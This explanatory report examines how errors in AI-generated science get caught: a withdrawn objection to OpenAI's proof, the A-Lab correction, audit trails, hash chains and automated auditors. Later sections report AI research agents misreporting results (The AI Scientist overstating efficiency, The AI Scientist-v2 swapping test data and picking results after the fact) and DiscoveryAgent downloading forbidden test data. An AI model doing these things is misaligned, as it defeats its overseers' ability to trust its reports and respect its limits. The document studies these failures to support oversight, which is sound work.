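Critics make mistakes too, as happened with one of OpenAI's ten August proofs. The proof concerns games in which two cooperating players each answer a question from a referee. The players can't talk to each other but may share entangled particles. OpenAI's theorem, called quantum parallel repetition, is that if even the best strategy sometimes loses, the players' chance of winning *n* copies of the game at once falls exponentially as *n* grows.

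Like the other nine, this proof came with a Lean version, and OpenAI said it took responsibility for correctness. A researcher at the company also sent the manuscript to several outsiders a few days before release, including Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version of the theorem in 2016.

Yuen received OpenAI's proof about quantum parallel repetition before its release, but he was busy and didn't read it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), written the day after release, he says he presumes the proof is correct because there is supposedly a Lean version. He thought checking the calculations might take him an afternoon, though understanding why the approach works would take longer. The manuscript made the approach harder to understand because it spent a lot of space on routine preparation and introduced the crucial step deep in the paper with hardly any explanation.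 If OpenAI had listed him as an expert who received the proof early, readers could easily have assumed that he had checked it.

#### The missing bar

Later in August, the first version of *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reported that a condition was the wrong way round in a lemma, a smaller result that the main proof relies on.

Let *W*ᵢ be the event that the players win game *i*, and let *θ* be their chance of winning all *n* games. The lemma's proof builds a set *D* of games, one game at a time. Each step calculates the players' average chance of losing across the remaining games, given that they have won every game in *D*. If that average is above a chosen number *δ*, at least one remaining game has a chance of loss above *δ*, and the proof adds that game to *D*.

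Each addition multiplies the chance of winning every game in *D* by less than 1 − *δ*. But this chance can never drop below *θ*, because players who win all *n* games have also won the ones in *D*. After *k* additions, therefore,

*θ* < (1 − *δ*)ᵏ, which gives *k* < log(1/*θ*)/*δ*.

If there are at least seven games, the players win all of them half of the time, and *δ* is 0.1, the process stops after at most six additions. Once it stops, the players have an average chance of at least 90% of winning one of the remaining games.

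In the manuscript, a bar over *W*ᵢ means that the players lose game *i*. The software that Sienicki and Sienicki used to extract text from the PDF dropped the bar, so they read a condition about the average chance of losing as one about the average chance of winning. The misread version is wrong, and they gave a valid counterexample to it. In their example, the players have a 95% chance of winning both games and otherwise lose both, and *δ* is 0.1. The average chance of winning is above 10%, so the misread procedure continues and looks for a game with a chance of loss above 10%, but each game's chance of loss is only 5%. The procedure OpenAI published correctly stops immediately.

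Sienicki and Sienicki found the missing bar when they rechecked the typeset page, and they withdrew the objection in a revised version on 25 August. They kept the rest of their audit, in which they rebuild the lemma from scratch and examine several later steps. One concern was that the proof assumes the players have already won the games in *D*, which may be very unlikely. Dividing by such a small probability could ruin the final bound, but they found that another factor cancels it.

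They also checked the arithmetic in the proof's final contradiction. If the best chance of winning one game is 1 − *ε* and the theorem were false, the players could build a strategy for a single game that loses less than *ε*/4 + *ε*/4 + *ε*/8 = 5*ε*/8 of the time. This is impossible, because every strategy loses at least *ε* of the time. The pair found no confirmed error in the steps they examined and no obvious difference between the main theorem in the manuscript and the one in Lean, but they don't claim to have certified the whole chapter.

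A reader's objection is also a finding, and its reliability depends on how common real mistakes are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 published lemmas contain a real mistake. A reader notices 14 of those 20 and wrongly objects to 2% of the 980 correct lemmas, which is about 20. More than half of the reader's objections are then mistaken, even though the reader rarely misjudges a lemma.

There were two warning signs in this case. The next line of the proof made sense only with the bar in place, and Lean had accepted the theorem, though this second sign was weaker because Lean had not checked the manuscript's prose. Sienicki and Sienicki now recommend keeping an image of the typeset page, or a quotation from the source, before publishing any alleged error of this kind. The same precaution makes sense when a model reviews papers from extracted text. Jin and colleagues also converted their PDFs to plain text,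 but they were looking for a sentence about ChatGPT, so a lost bar would hardly matter.

#### The other nine proofs

The pair also organised reviews of the other chapters. By 27 August they had 23 documents, including 18 assessments of particular chapters, and no confirmed substantive error remained in any of the ten main results. This is encouraging, but Sienicki and Sienicki took part in the reviews they were summarising, and they caution that the 18 assessments may not represent 18 independent reviewers. They say the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture most needs further checking.

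Some support came from outside the reviews. According to the pair, a later paper proves a stronger result than OpenAI's on the closest vector problem, a question about lattices that matters for cryptography. If both results make the same assumptions, the stronger one implies OpenAI's, so a reader who trusts the later proof doesn't need to rely on OpenAI's proof.

### A-Lab's new materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) presented results from A-Lab, the automated laboratory at Berkeley. According to Chemistry World, the team claimed 41 new inorganic compounds from 58 attempts over 17 days, a 71% success rate.

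Robots made each powder and measured how it scattered X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. Software identified the product by Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern that a proposed crystal structure should produce and adjusts the details until the pattern matches the measured peaks as closely as possible. The paper then went through peer review at *Nature*.

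Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London with decades of experience in X-ray crystallography, wrote on X that some of the identifications looked seriously wrong and that some of the compounds were already known. He told VentureBeat (*AI meets materials science*) that some calculated patterns were "not even a little bit close" to the data.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, replied on LinkedIn with new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. He conceded that a person could do a better refinement, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The evidence answered only part of Palgrave's criticism, because the same elements can form different crystals, or a mixture of them.

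#### The 2024 critique

In March 2024, Palgrave and colleagues at Princeton and University College London published a full re-analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had not made any new materials. They looked most closely at the 36 products that A-Lab had classed as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the product by weight. They found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of them:

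| Error | Products affected (out of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurements very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are arranged as predicted, and a known version with a random arrangement exists | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common error concerns crystals in which two metals can occupy the same kind of position. The metals follow a regular pattern in an ordered crystal and are mixed at random in a disordered one. A-Lab's targets were often ordered versions of materials that chemists already knew in disordered form, so the team needed evidence that the metals were ordered to show that it had made something new.

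One target contained lead, tin, antimony and oxygen. Its predicted X-ray pattern was almost identical to that of a known disordered compound, partly because tin and antimony have nearly the same number of electrons and so scatter X-rays similarly. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measurements with this compound and ordinary tin oxide.

A-Lab tested whether the target could explain the X-ray pattern, but it also needed to test whether known materials could explain it equally well. Its test for novelty had a similar gap. A-Lab chose targets that one database, the Materials Project, listed as theoretical because they were absent from a second database of known crystals. But the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds of this kind, and the second database is incomplete, so a target could count as new even though chemists had known its disordered version for decades. Yin, Du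 and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, mention laboratory novelty claims that depend on an unstated rule as a typical failure of automated science, whereas A-Lab stated its rule but the rule was too weak to support the claim.

More reliable fitting software would have solved only part of the problem, since 17 of the 35 faulty analyses did not involve a very poor fit. But a little expert checking would probably have exposed the problem with the other 18. If 18 of 36 fits were visibly bad, a crystallographer who checked five at random would have had a 98% chance of seeing at least one bad fit.

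Leeman and colleagues had worse data than the people they were criticising, because they had to reconstruct the measurements from the plots in the paper's supplement. Their software had trouble identifying the green dots that marked the observed values, so they recovered those values by adding the calculated curve to the curve showing the difference between calculation and measurement. They admit that the result is poorer than the original data and don't claim that their own fits are definitive.

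#### The 2026 correction

*Nature* published a correction on 19 January 2026, almost 26 months after the original paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) say that by "novel" they meant new to the platform that made the predictions, "not necessarily new to science". They reworded the claim, and the paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

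The team also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The team removed one of the 41 compounds because it had been included in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40, it confirmed A-Lab's conclusion for 36 and found the evidence inconclusive for four. The corrected total is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. Northwestern University's Helix puts the share of misattributed compounds at 12%, which would fit if it counted the removed compound and the four inconclusive ones out of the original 41. But the X-ray data neither confirm nor rule out those four identifications, so some may still be right.

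The critics found errors in 35 of 36 analyses, while the correction confirmed 36 of 40 conclusions. The two 36s are different sets. The critics' 36 excludes seven partial successes but includes two compounds that A-Lab made only with human help. The critics also counted faults in the published analysis, whereas the correction counted conclusions that survived a new one. Both results can be correct because a conclusion can be right even if the published fit was poor.

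The correction concedes the critics' main point about novelty. The identifications are harder for outsiders to judge, because the people who confirmed 36 of them had also made the original claim. Independent reviewers did then assess the new analysis. For the disordered materials, evidence from a second method that can distinguish the metals would be more convincing than another fit to the same X-ray data.

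### Who caught the errors

In both of these projects, outsiders caught the mistakes after release. Internal reviewers may catch more than the public record shows, because teams have little reason to publish the errors they fix before release. The Erdős team is an exception, as it explained why its count of new solutions had shrunk before publication.

| | First Proof, problem 2 | Objection to OpenAI's August proof | A-Lab |
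|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or doubtful claim | The proof is likely to be correct | A condition in the proof is reversed | The 41 compounds are new and correctly identified |
| Checks before release | OpenAI staff, ChatGPT and comments from experts on some proofs | The critics' reading of extracted text | Automated fitting, then peer review |
| Who found the problem | The organisers and other mathematicians | The critics themselves | Palgrave, then a larger group of chemists |
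| Time until someone found it | Within six days | Within weeks | Within days |
| Result | OpenAI changed its assessment | The critics withdrew the objection | Correction after almost 26 months |

Expertise mattered most in the A-Lab case. The original team included materials scientists, who had general knowledge of the field. Palgrave had more specific experience with X-ray patterns, and he and his colleagues knew the older literature on disordered crystals. A reviewer for a machine-made finding should therefore have experience with the method that produced the evidence, as well as knowledge of the subject.

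Better information explains success only in the First Proof case, where the organisers had the answers. Palgrave's group succeeded with worse data than the original team had, because many of the faults were visible in the published plots. Working from a poor copy is still risky, especially when the critic doesn't know it is poor. Palgrave's group knew that its reconstructed data were imperfect and allowed for it, but Sienicki and Sienicki did not realise at first that their text was missing a symbol. Publishing raw measurements and manuscript source files would make both kinds of criticism more reliable.

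Motive is harder to assess. OpenAI was testing its own model, and A-Lab's developers wanted to show that their laboratory worked, so both had reasons to hope the results were right. Outsiders don't share that hope, but they may want credit for finding a flaw in a famous result. This can make them search harder, but also believe too quickly that they have found one.

Yuen had the expertise, the manuscript and a personal interest in the problem, but he didn't have time to check the proof before its release. First Proof dealt with this in its second batch by paying referees and bringing them together for two days.

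In all three cases, somebody noticed the problem quickly, but these were prominent claims from OpenAI and in *Nature*. Most of the 510 problems that Jin and colleagues' model labelled as resolved will get much less attention, and an error in one of those papers could go unnoticed for years.

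## Audit trails that let someone check a claim

The chemists who re-analysed A-Lab's X-ray patterns had to recover the measurements from plots in the paper's supplement. With a good audit trail, they could have opened the original file and seen which program fitted the data and who accepted the result.

People use "audit trail" loosely for any stored history. Four kinds of record are worth keeping apart:

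| Record | Contents | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Run log | Commands, model calls, outputs and error messages, in order | What the software did |
| Version history | Successive copies of each file | What changed in a file |
| Provenance | Links from a claim back to its data, code, sources and decisions | What the claim rests on |
| Audit trail | Every action on a finding, with the time, the person or program responsible, and the reason | Who did what to the finding, and why |

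### The record of one finding

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's technical standards, published a general vocabulary for provenance called PROV in 2013. It has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a dataset, a script or a claim. An *activity* is something that happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities, such as running a script. An *agent* bears responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, a company or a program.

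Suppose a community garden grows 40 tomato plants, gives 20 of them seaweed feed, and asks a research agent whether the feed worked. The full record might look like this:

| Entry | Time | Agent | Activity | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 Sept, 09:10 | Priya | Uploads the harvest weights | – | Dataset D1, 41 rows |
| 2 | 09:14 | Research agent | Runs script S1 to compare average yields | D1, S1 | Result R1: fed plants yielded 15% more |
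| 3 | 09:20 | Data checker | Rejects R1 because plant 17 appears twice | D1, R1 | Rejection notice |
| 4 | 09:22 | Research agent | Deletes the duplicate row | D1 | Dataset D2, 40 rows |
| 5 | 09:25 | Research agent | Runs S1 again | D2, S1 | Result R2: fed plants yielded 12% more |
| 6 | 09:31 | Research agent | Drafts a claim | R2 | Claim C1: "Seaweed feed raises tomato yields by 12%" |
| 7 | 3 Sept, 14:05 | Tomas | Edits the claim because the fed plants stood in a sunnier bed | C1 | Claim C2: "In this garden, plants given seaweed feed yielded 12% more" |
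| 8 | 15:40 | Ines | Signs: "I reran S1 on D2 and compared the result with C2" | D2, S1, C2 | Sign-off |

A reader can find the provenance of the final claim by starting at C2 and following the links back to C1, R2, D2 and D1. The rejected result R1 is not on that path, so a reader who has only the provenance would not learn that the first analysis gave 15%, but the audit trail includes it.

The rejection was harmless here. But if the agent had discarded five analyses that found no effect and kept a sixth that found one, the provenance of its claim could look just as much in order.

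The other two records would also have gaps. A run log would contain both runs of the script but probably not Tomas's edit, which he made in a text editor. A version history would show that a row disappeared between D1 and D2, but not necessarily why.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

In append-only storage, people and programs can add entries but can't change or delete them. If Priya later discovers that the garden's scale was broken, she adds a ninth entry that marks C2 as doubtful and leaves the first eight unchanged. Yin and colleagues propose the same rule for research agents, so that a system can reject a claim without changing the record of how it came to accept that claim.

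Whoever administers the storage can usually get around such a rule. A hash chain makes the change detectable by using a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the text gives a completely different one. For a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

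1. The software computes the hash of entry 1.
2. It puts that hash in front of entry 2 and computes the hash of the two together.
3. It repeats this for each new entry, so that *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ), where *e*ᵢ is the new entry and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash.
4. It regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside the organisation.
5. To check the record, an auditor recomputes the chain from the beginning and compares the result with the outside copy.

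Here is a toy version with numbers instead of text. Start from 0. For each entry, multiply the previous result by 3, add the entry and keep the last two digits. The entries 15, 12 and 20 then give 15, 57 and 91. If someone changes the first entry to 14, the results become 14, 54 and 82, and the last one no longer matches. (This function would be useless in practice, because the forger could also change 20 to 29 and get back to 91.)

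Without the outside copy, the record's owner could alter entry 3 and recompute every hash after it, and the chain would still look consistent. Git, the version-control program that most software teams use, also links its saved versions by hashes, but a project's owner can rewrite its history, and only someone who kept an earlier hash can prove that it changed.

A hash chain can show tampering, but it can't show that an entry was true to begin with. If Priya misread the scale by half a kilo, the chain preserves the wrong weight. It also can't reveal that an entry was never made, for example because the agent ran an analysis before anyone switched on the recording. The software that runs the analyses should therefore write the entries itself, instead of letting the research agent choose what to report.

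### How much work a check should take

A record can be complete and still take so long to read that nobody uses it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, February 2026) accounts for this in its proposed definition of an *auditable* research agent. Independent reviewers must be able to verify the agent's claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only its output, a structured record of provenance and the sources it cites. An agent does not meet the definition if reviewers have to repeat experiments or piece together its reasoning from logs.

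They don't think logs are enough, and one of their examples comes from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist. The agent was supposed to make neural network training more energy-efficient. Its new method increased accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. Its paper still presented this as improved training efficiency. The logs contained the numbers, but nothing connected them to the original aim, and the evaluators spent hours working out what had happened.

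Rasheed and colleagues suggest four measures:

- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- *Audit effort* is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

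A small constructed example illustrates the first three measures. In it, a report makes three claims and contains four citations. A reader can trace only one claim, so coverage is 0.33. Only one citation supports its claim, so soundness is 0.25. The report mentions neither of the two contradictions in its sources, so contradiction transparency is 0.

Coverage and soundness have to be read together, because an agent could reach full coverage by attaching a real paper to every sentence, even if half of those papers were about something else. Contradiction transparency is harder to measure, because someone has to know about all the conflicts in the sources, including those the agent missed.

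The definition has two problems. An agent can write a report in a few minutes, and few human checks are much faster, so it makes more sense to compare the time a check takes with the time a person would have needed to do the research. The ban on repeating experiments also seems too strict for computational work. Ines could rerun the tomato script in a second, and that was probably her best check.

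Measuring audit effort also requires timing people as they check claims. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources behind a claim as an automatic substitute, but by that measure a claim that rests on a single 166-page proof would look easy to check.

### Records organised around claims

A typical log is organised by event, so a reviewer who wants to check one sentence may have to search thousands of model calls. Yin and colleagues want research systems to organise their records around artifacts instead. An artifact can be a dataset, a program, a draft, a physical sample or a claim, and each has a permanent identifier. The system attaches every test result to the artifact it concerns. It can export the record to PROV for sharing, with artifacts as entities and the steps that create them as activities.

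In the main example, an agent writes in its paper that a new method improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, although the experiment showed a smaller gain or none. The system stores the sentence as a claim and links it to the exact row and value in the results. A checking program compares the claimed number with the recorded one and labels the claim "unsupported". A reviewer can then list every claim in the paper with that label.

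The link to an exact row could expose the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, because a reviewer can see which run each number came from. The approach depends on the software turning every important sentence into a claim, since any sentence it overlooks won't have a record. Yin and colleagues stress that a recorded claim can still be false.

XCientist, a research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, specifies in advance what evidence a claim will need. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes its two main records. An *evidence graph* connects passages from the literature to methods, their limitations, and the conditions under which others tested them. A *validation contract* then lists the program to build, the comparisons to run and the files to produce. Separate validators inspect the output before the work moves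 to the next stage.

The contracts are meant to prevent *claim drift*, a mismatch between a claim the system has accepted and the evidence behind it. For example, an agent might propose an addition to an existing model, build a replacement instead, and report the score as if it had tested the addition. Wang and colleagues saw something like this in a run of The AI Scientist-v2. If the agent had updated its description to match what it built, there would have been no drift.

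They audited the records of XCientist and three other systems on three machine-learning tasks. For each claim, they asked, where applicable, whether the cited source supported the idea, whether the program matched the idea, and whether the experiment supported the conclusion. The table totals their counts across the three tasks, and a claim can appear under more than one question.

| System | Judgements | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable |
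|---|---|---|---|
| XCientist | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) |

XCientist did better than every other system on the headline measure, which combines the last two columns, for each task and question. But nearly all of its advantage comes from fewer unverifiable claims. Among the cases the auditors could decide, 3 of XCientist's 336 were mismatches (0.9%), compared with 1 of EvoScientist's 55 (1.8%). That difference is far too small to show that XCientist makes fewer mistakes. EvoScientist's 56 undecided cases could contain many mismatches or none.

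The results suggest that XCientist's claims are easier to check, which is the purpose of its records. But the developers audited their own system, and it supplied about three times as many claims as each of the other systems. If many of these were easy to verify, that alone would have improved its figures.

Good records also show which claims the evidence doesn't support. On one task, XCientist designed a memory for language-model agents that raised their answer-quality score from 0.306 to 0.391. Tests isolating some of the memory's components were missing, so the records support the claim that the whole system improved, but not claims about which part was responsible.

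### An automated auditor with and without the record

Controlled experiments can test how much a record helps. The eight-person study described earlier suggested that reviewers find more planted errors when they have the research record and an AI auditor. *DiscoveryAgent* also tested the auditor without people.

The developers took 50 claims from a report that DiscoveryAgent had written about classifying stars whose brightness varies. In each of five rounds, they corrupted a different random sample of 25 claims, for example by changing a number, removing a caveat or describing a validation step that never happened. The auditor then labeled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as detecting an error.

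The developers scored the auditors with F1, which combines two rates. *Recall* is the share of corrupted claims that the auditor flags, so it is the catch rate. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that really are corrupted. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If an auditor flags 24 of the 25 corrupted claims and one sound claim, its precision, recall and F1 are all 96%. If it flags only 4 corrupted claims and no sound ones, its precision is 100%, its recall is 16%, and its F1 is 28%.

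The strongest auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an average F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so with the report alone the model must have missed most of the errors. This is reasonable, since nobody can tell from a report alone that a figure of 59% used to be 44%.

DiscoveryAgent saves its complete state and a readable summary after every query. It files these by round and query, and labels each version of its code the same way. An auditor can therefore go straight to the step that produced a given number.

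#### Evidence in the wrong place

The developers repeated the test on reports from two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent, and gave the auditor whatever records those systems had left. The auditors did worse, even though the evidence they needed was often there:

- In Kosmos's report, the developers raised the share of stars with data in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed. The summary of the dataset didn't include the true figure and only pointed to another file.
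- They also lowered the rate at which Kosmos's model confused two rare types of star from 43% to 34%. Five of nine auditors noticed. The true figure was buried in a notebook's output and missing from the main results table.
- In the coding agent's report, they deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, because the evidence was spread over several experiments.
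- They inflated the coding agent's scores for rare types of star, and seven of nine auditors noticed. Several summaries mixed results from different versions of the model.

These cases support linking each claim to an exact value. They also suggest that any team should keep one table of current results and label every number in it with the run that produced it.

The developers chose the test and built one of the three systems, so an outside replication would be valuable. The corruptions also differed in difficulty between systems, but DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after the developers adjusted for this.

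Half of the claims were false, which is probably far more than in a normal report. If only 50 of 1,000 claims were false, and an auditor caught 96% of them but wrongly flagged 4% of the true ones, only about 56% of its flags would be correct. A person would still have only 86 claims to check.

More importantly, the auditor only compared reports with records, so a faithful report of a wrong analysis would pass. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had to identify families of related genes and grouped genes whose names began with the same letters, which makes no biological sense. The report matched the code, and a later audit found the mistake only by checking whether the method itself was sound.

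### Detecting bad research practice from the paper alone

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studies faults that are harder to spot than a wrong number. It tests two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, on an invented puzzle that neither could have seen in training.

In one experiment, they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so no honest method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. The code explained why. The system had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with a dataset of its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. (*The Age of AI Agents* lists test data leaking into training among the faults in these systems, but Luo and colleagues did not see either system do that.)

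Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. Each system had to pick one of five candidate studies, and a reader of the final paper would see only the one it picked. The researchers had swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 picked that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, but never when the scores had not been swapped.

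They then asked an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect four such faults. They tested it on 200 projects for each fault, half of which had the fault. The model saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Caught: paper alone | Caught: with logs and code | False alarms: paper alone | False alarms: with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
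| Test data used in training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Result selected after the fact | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

The model's verdicts were right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance level, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

Suppose 10% of submitted projects have a fault. If a journal gave the model only the papers, about 10% of the flagged projects would be faulty, so a flagged project would be no more likely to have a fault than any other submission. If the model also had the logs and code, about 22% of the flagged projects would be faulty. An editor could use those flags to decide where to look first, but they would be much too weak a basis for rejecting a paper.

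Part of the improvement may come from the study's design. Neither system had used test data in training, so the researchers created that fault and some others by hand, changing the code and then altering the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, nobody could have caught these faults by reading it, so the comparison was bound to favour the code. The model is also old by now, and the study gives no separate figures for logs without code.

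Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every paper an AI system produces. Most of the systems in Ding and colleagues' survey came without seeds or traces, so many developers would have to change their habits to comply. Early robot scientists were easier to check because, according to the same survey, they recorded their hypotheses and provenance in machine-readable form, which let people audit every claim.

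### What regulated laboratories must record

Companies that develop and make medicines have had to keep electronic audit trails for much longer than AI research agents have existed. In the United States, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations has applied since 1997 to electronic records that companies keep under the rules of the Food and Drug Administration. Its main requirements for these records are:

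- The system must automatically record the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record.
- A change must not hide the earlier information.
- The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record itself and let inspectors read and copy it.
- A signature must include the signer's printed name, the date and time, and its meaning, such as review, approval or authorship. The system must tie it to the record so that nobody can move it to another one.

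The European Union's equivalent for medicine manufacturers is Annex 11 to its guide on good manufacturing practice. The 2011 version is more flexible about when a system needs an audit trail, which companies must decide based on the risk. Companies are also expected to record the reason for each change or deletion, which the audit-trail clause in Part 11 does not mention, and they must review their audit trails regularly.

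The record of the tomato experiment contains most of this information. A regulated laboratory would also have to validate its software and control who can log in.

Both sets of rules were written when people made most of the entries. If an AI agent works under a scientist's login, the audit trail will attribute the agent's changes to her. A laboratory can avoid this by giving each agent its own account and recording the model version and the person responsible for the agent.

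In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft revision of Annex 11 and a new draft Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. Draft Annex 22 covers models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It says companies should not use generative AI or large language models for critical tasks, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For less critical tasks, qualified staff would have to make sure the output is suitable. A company that relies on human review to make up for lighter testing of a model would have to keep records of that review.

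The consultation closed on 7 October 2025. The draft is not binding unless the Commission adopts it, and the final wording may differ, so companies should check the Commission's current text before relying on the draft.

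## Withdrawing a finding after it has been accepted

The audit log is append-only, so people reverse a finding's status by adding a later entry that lowers it and gives the reason. People sometimes ask for a "reversible audit log", but the phrase is confusing because it suggests that somebody can erase a mistake from the log.

GraceDB, the public database of gravitational-wave candidates, keeps retracted candidates listed. For example, it still shows S240624cd, a candidate from 24 June 2024, with the comment "RETRACTED" beside the original estimate that noise would produce a similar candidate about once in four years. An astronomer who pointed a telescope at it that night can therefore learn that it was retracted.

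Keeping a record of the withdrawn finding and the reason for its withdrawal also saves work. An agent that has drawn a wrong conclusion from a dataset will probably draw it again the next time it analyses the data, and the pipeline can then match the repeated claim to the record without another expert review.

### Demotion, correction, retraction and saved states

| Act | What changes | Example |
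|---|---|---|
| Demotion | The status of a finding | A crash goes from "reproduced" back to "reported" because the test computer was faulty |
| Correction | The wording or numbers of a claim | "12% more tomatoes" becomes "9% more tomatoes" |
| Retraction | The status, with a public notice that readers should no longer rely on the finding | A journal retracts a paper |
| Return to a saved state | The code, data and notes that the software works from | An agent resumes from Tuesday's files |

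One notice can combine several of these. The A-Lab correction reworded the claim of novelty, removed one compound and downgraded four others to inconclusive.

A correction can also narrow a claim that is partly right. In its genetics project, *DiscoveryAgent* reported that "relay genes", which respond to many genes and also influence many, were unusually promising drug targets. A later audit adjusted for the fact that scientists have studied some genes much more thoroughly than others. Only the link with small-molecule drugs held up, so the team qualified the claim instead of dropping it.

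Readers need to know which version of a corrected result they have. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), a catalogue of gravitational-wave detections, includes a reanalysis of data that GWTC-4.0 had already covered. The collaboration named the reanalysed results GWTC-4.1 to make clear that they replace the old ones.

Restoring software to a saved state does not change the status of any finding. If an agent emails a claim on Wednesday and the agent's owner then restores Tuesday's files, the claim is still in the recipient's inbox, and someone has to withdraw it separately.

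### Tracking what depended on the finding

Suppose an agent studies a bakery's sales and weather records, and the bakery accepts four of its findings, A to D. The bakery then discovers that the rainfall column was shifted by one day and withdraws finding A.

| Finding | How it used A | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| A: Rye bread sells better on rainy days | – | Withdrawn |
| B: Baking 20 extra rye loaves on rainy days would raise profits | As its only support | Returns to candidate |
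| C: Rye bread sells better in November than in June | As support, since November is wetter, alongside till receipts | Rechecked |
| D: Rye loaves stay fresh two days longer than white ones | As the reason for testing rye at all | Stands |

Finding B may still be true, but the bakery no longer has any reason to believe it. Finding C needs a recheck because its remaining support may be too weak. Suppose the odds of C were 0.2 before any evidence, finding A multiplied them by 5, and the receipts multiplied them by 6. The odds were then 6, or an 86% chance that C was true. Without A, they are 1.2, or a 55% chance. If the bakery requires 80%, C also becomes a candidate again.

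Finding D stands because the freshness test did not use the weather records. But a finding that motivates a test can also end up being treated as evidence for the result without anyone noticing. If the bakery had accepted D after testing only two loaves, because A had already convinced everyone that rye was special, D would need a recheck too.

The bakery should also look for findings that used the faulty rainfall column but did not rely on A. A claim that customers leave the outdoor tables before it rains, for example, could contain the same mistake, and following links from A would not lead to it.

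The whole procedure is:

1. When someone raises a credible objection, put the finding on hold and tell the people who use it.
2. Test the objection. It could be wrong, as the objection to OpenAI's proof was.
3. If the objection holds, add an entry with the new status, the reason, the evidence and the name of whoever decided.
4. Trace the error to its source, such as a dataset or a script, and list every finding that used that source.
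5. Follow the links forward from the withdrawn finding and from the source. Return findings with no remaining support to candidate, recheck those with other support, and leave those that used the finding only as motivation.
6. Repeat step 5 for every finding that has lost its status. A plan to buy a bigger oven might rest on B.
7. Tell everyone who received a copy, and correct the notes of any agent that is still working from it.
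8. Find out which check let the error through, and add the error to the cases used to test that check.

Steps 4 to 6 require links between findings that record what kind of support each one gives. A list of citations is not enough, since a paper may cite A as proof, as background or to dispute it.

### How DiscoveryAgent's developers restored an earlier state

In one test, DiscoveryAgent had to build, without human direction, a model that predicts how mutations affect proteins. The developers planned to score the model on data it had never seen. An AI auditor found that the agent was using stored predictions and traced them to the held-out test data, which the agent had downloaded despite instructions not to. The developers therefore could not trust the model's score.

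They identified the round in which the download happened and restored the saved state from the end of round 5. Before resuming at round 6, they blocked the web addresses of known sources of test results and further restricted the agent's access to files. They then ran more audits and found no access to the test data in the later rounds or in a separate run steered by a scientist.

Deleting the downloaded file would not have been enough, because conclusions drawn from the test data could have remained in DiscoveryAgent's memory and code. The agent adds its findings to the memory after each round, reads it at the start of the next, and keeps building on the same code. Discarding everything after round 5 was a crude form of dependency tracking. It probably threw away some good work, but nobody had to identify the contaminated conclusions.

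Such a return has limits:

- It can't recover the money and computing time already spent.
- It can't recall anything that has left the system, such as an email, a published paper or an order for chemicals.
- It doesn't make people forget. A researcher who has seen which model did best on the test data may steer the new run towards it.
- It doesn't change a language model's training. If the model learned the test answers before the project began, every saved state has the same problem.

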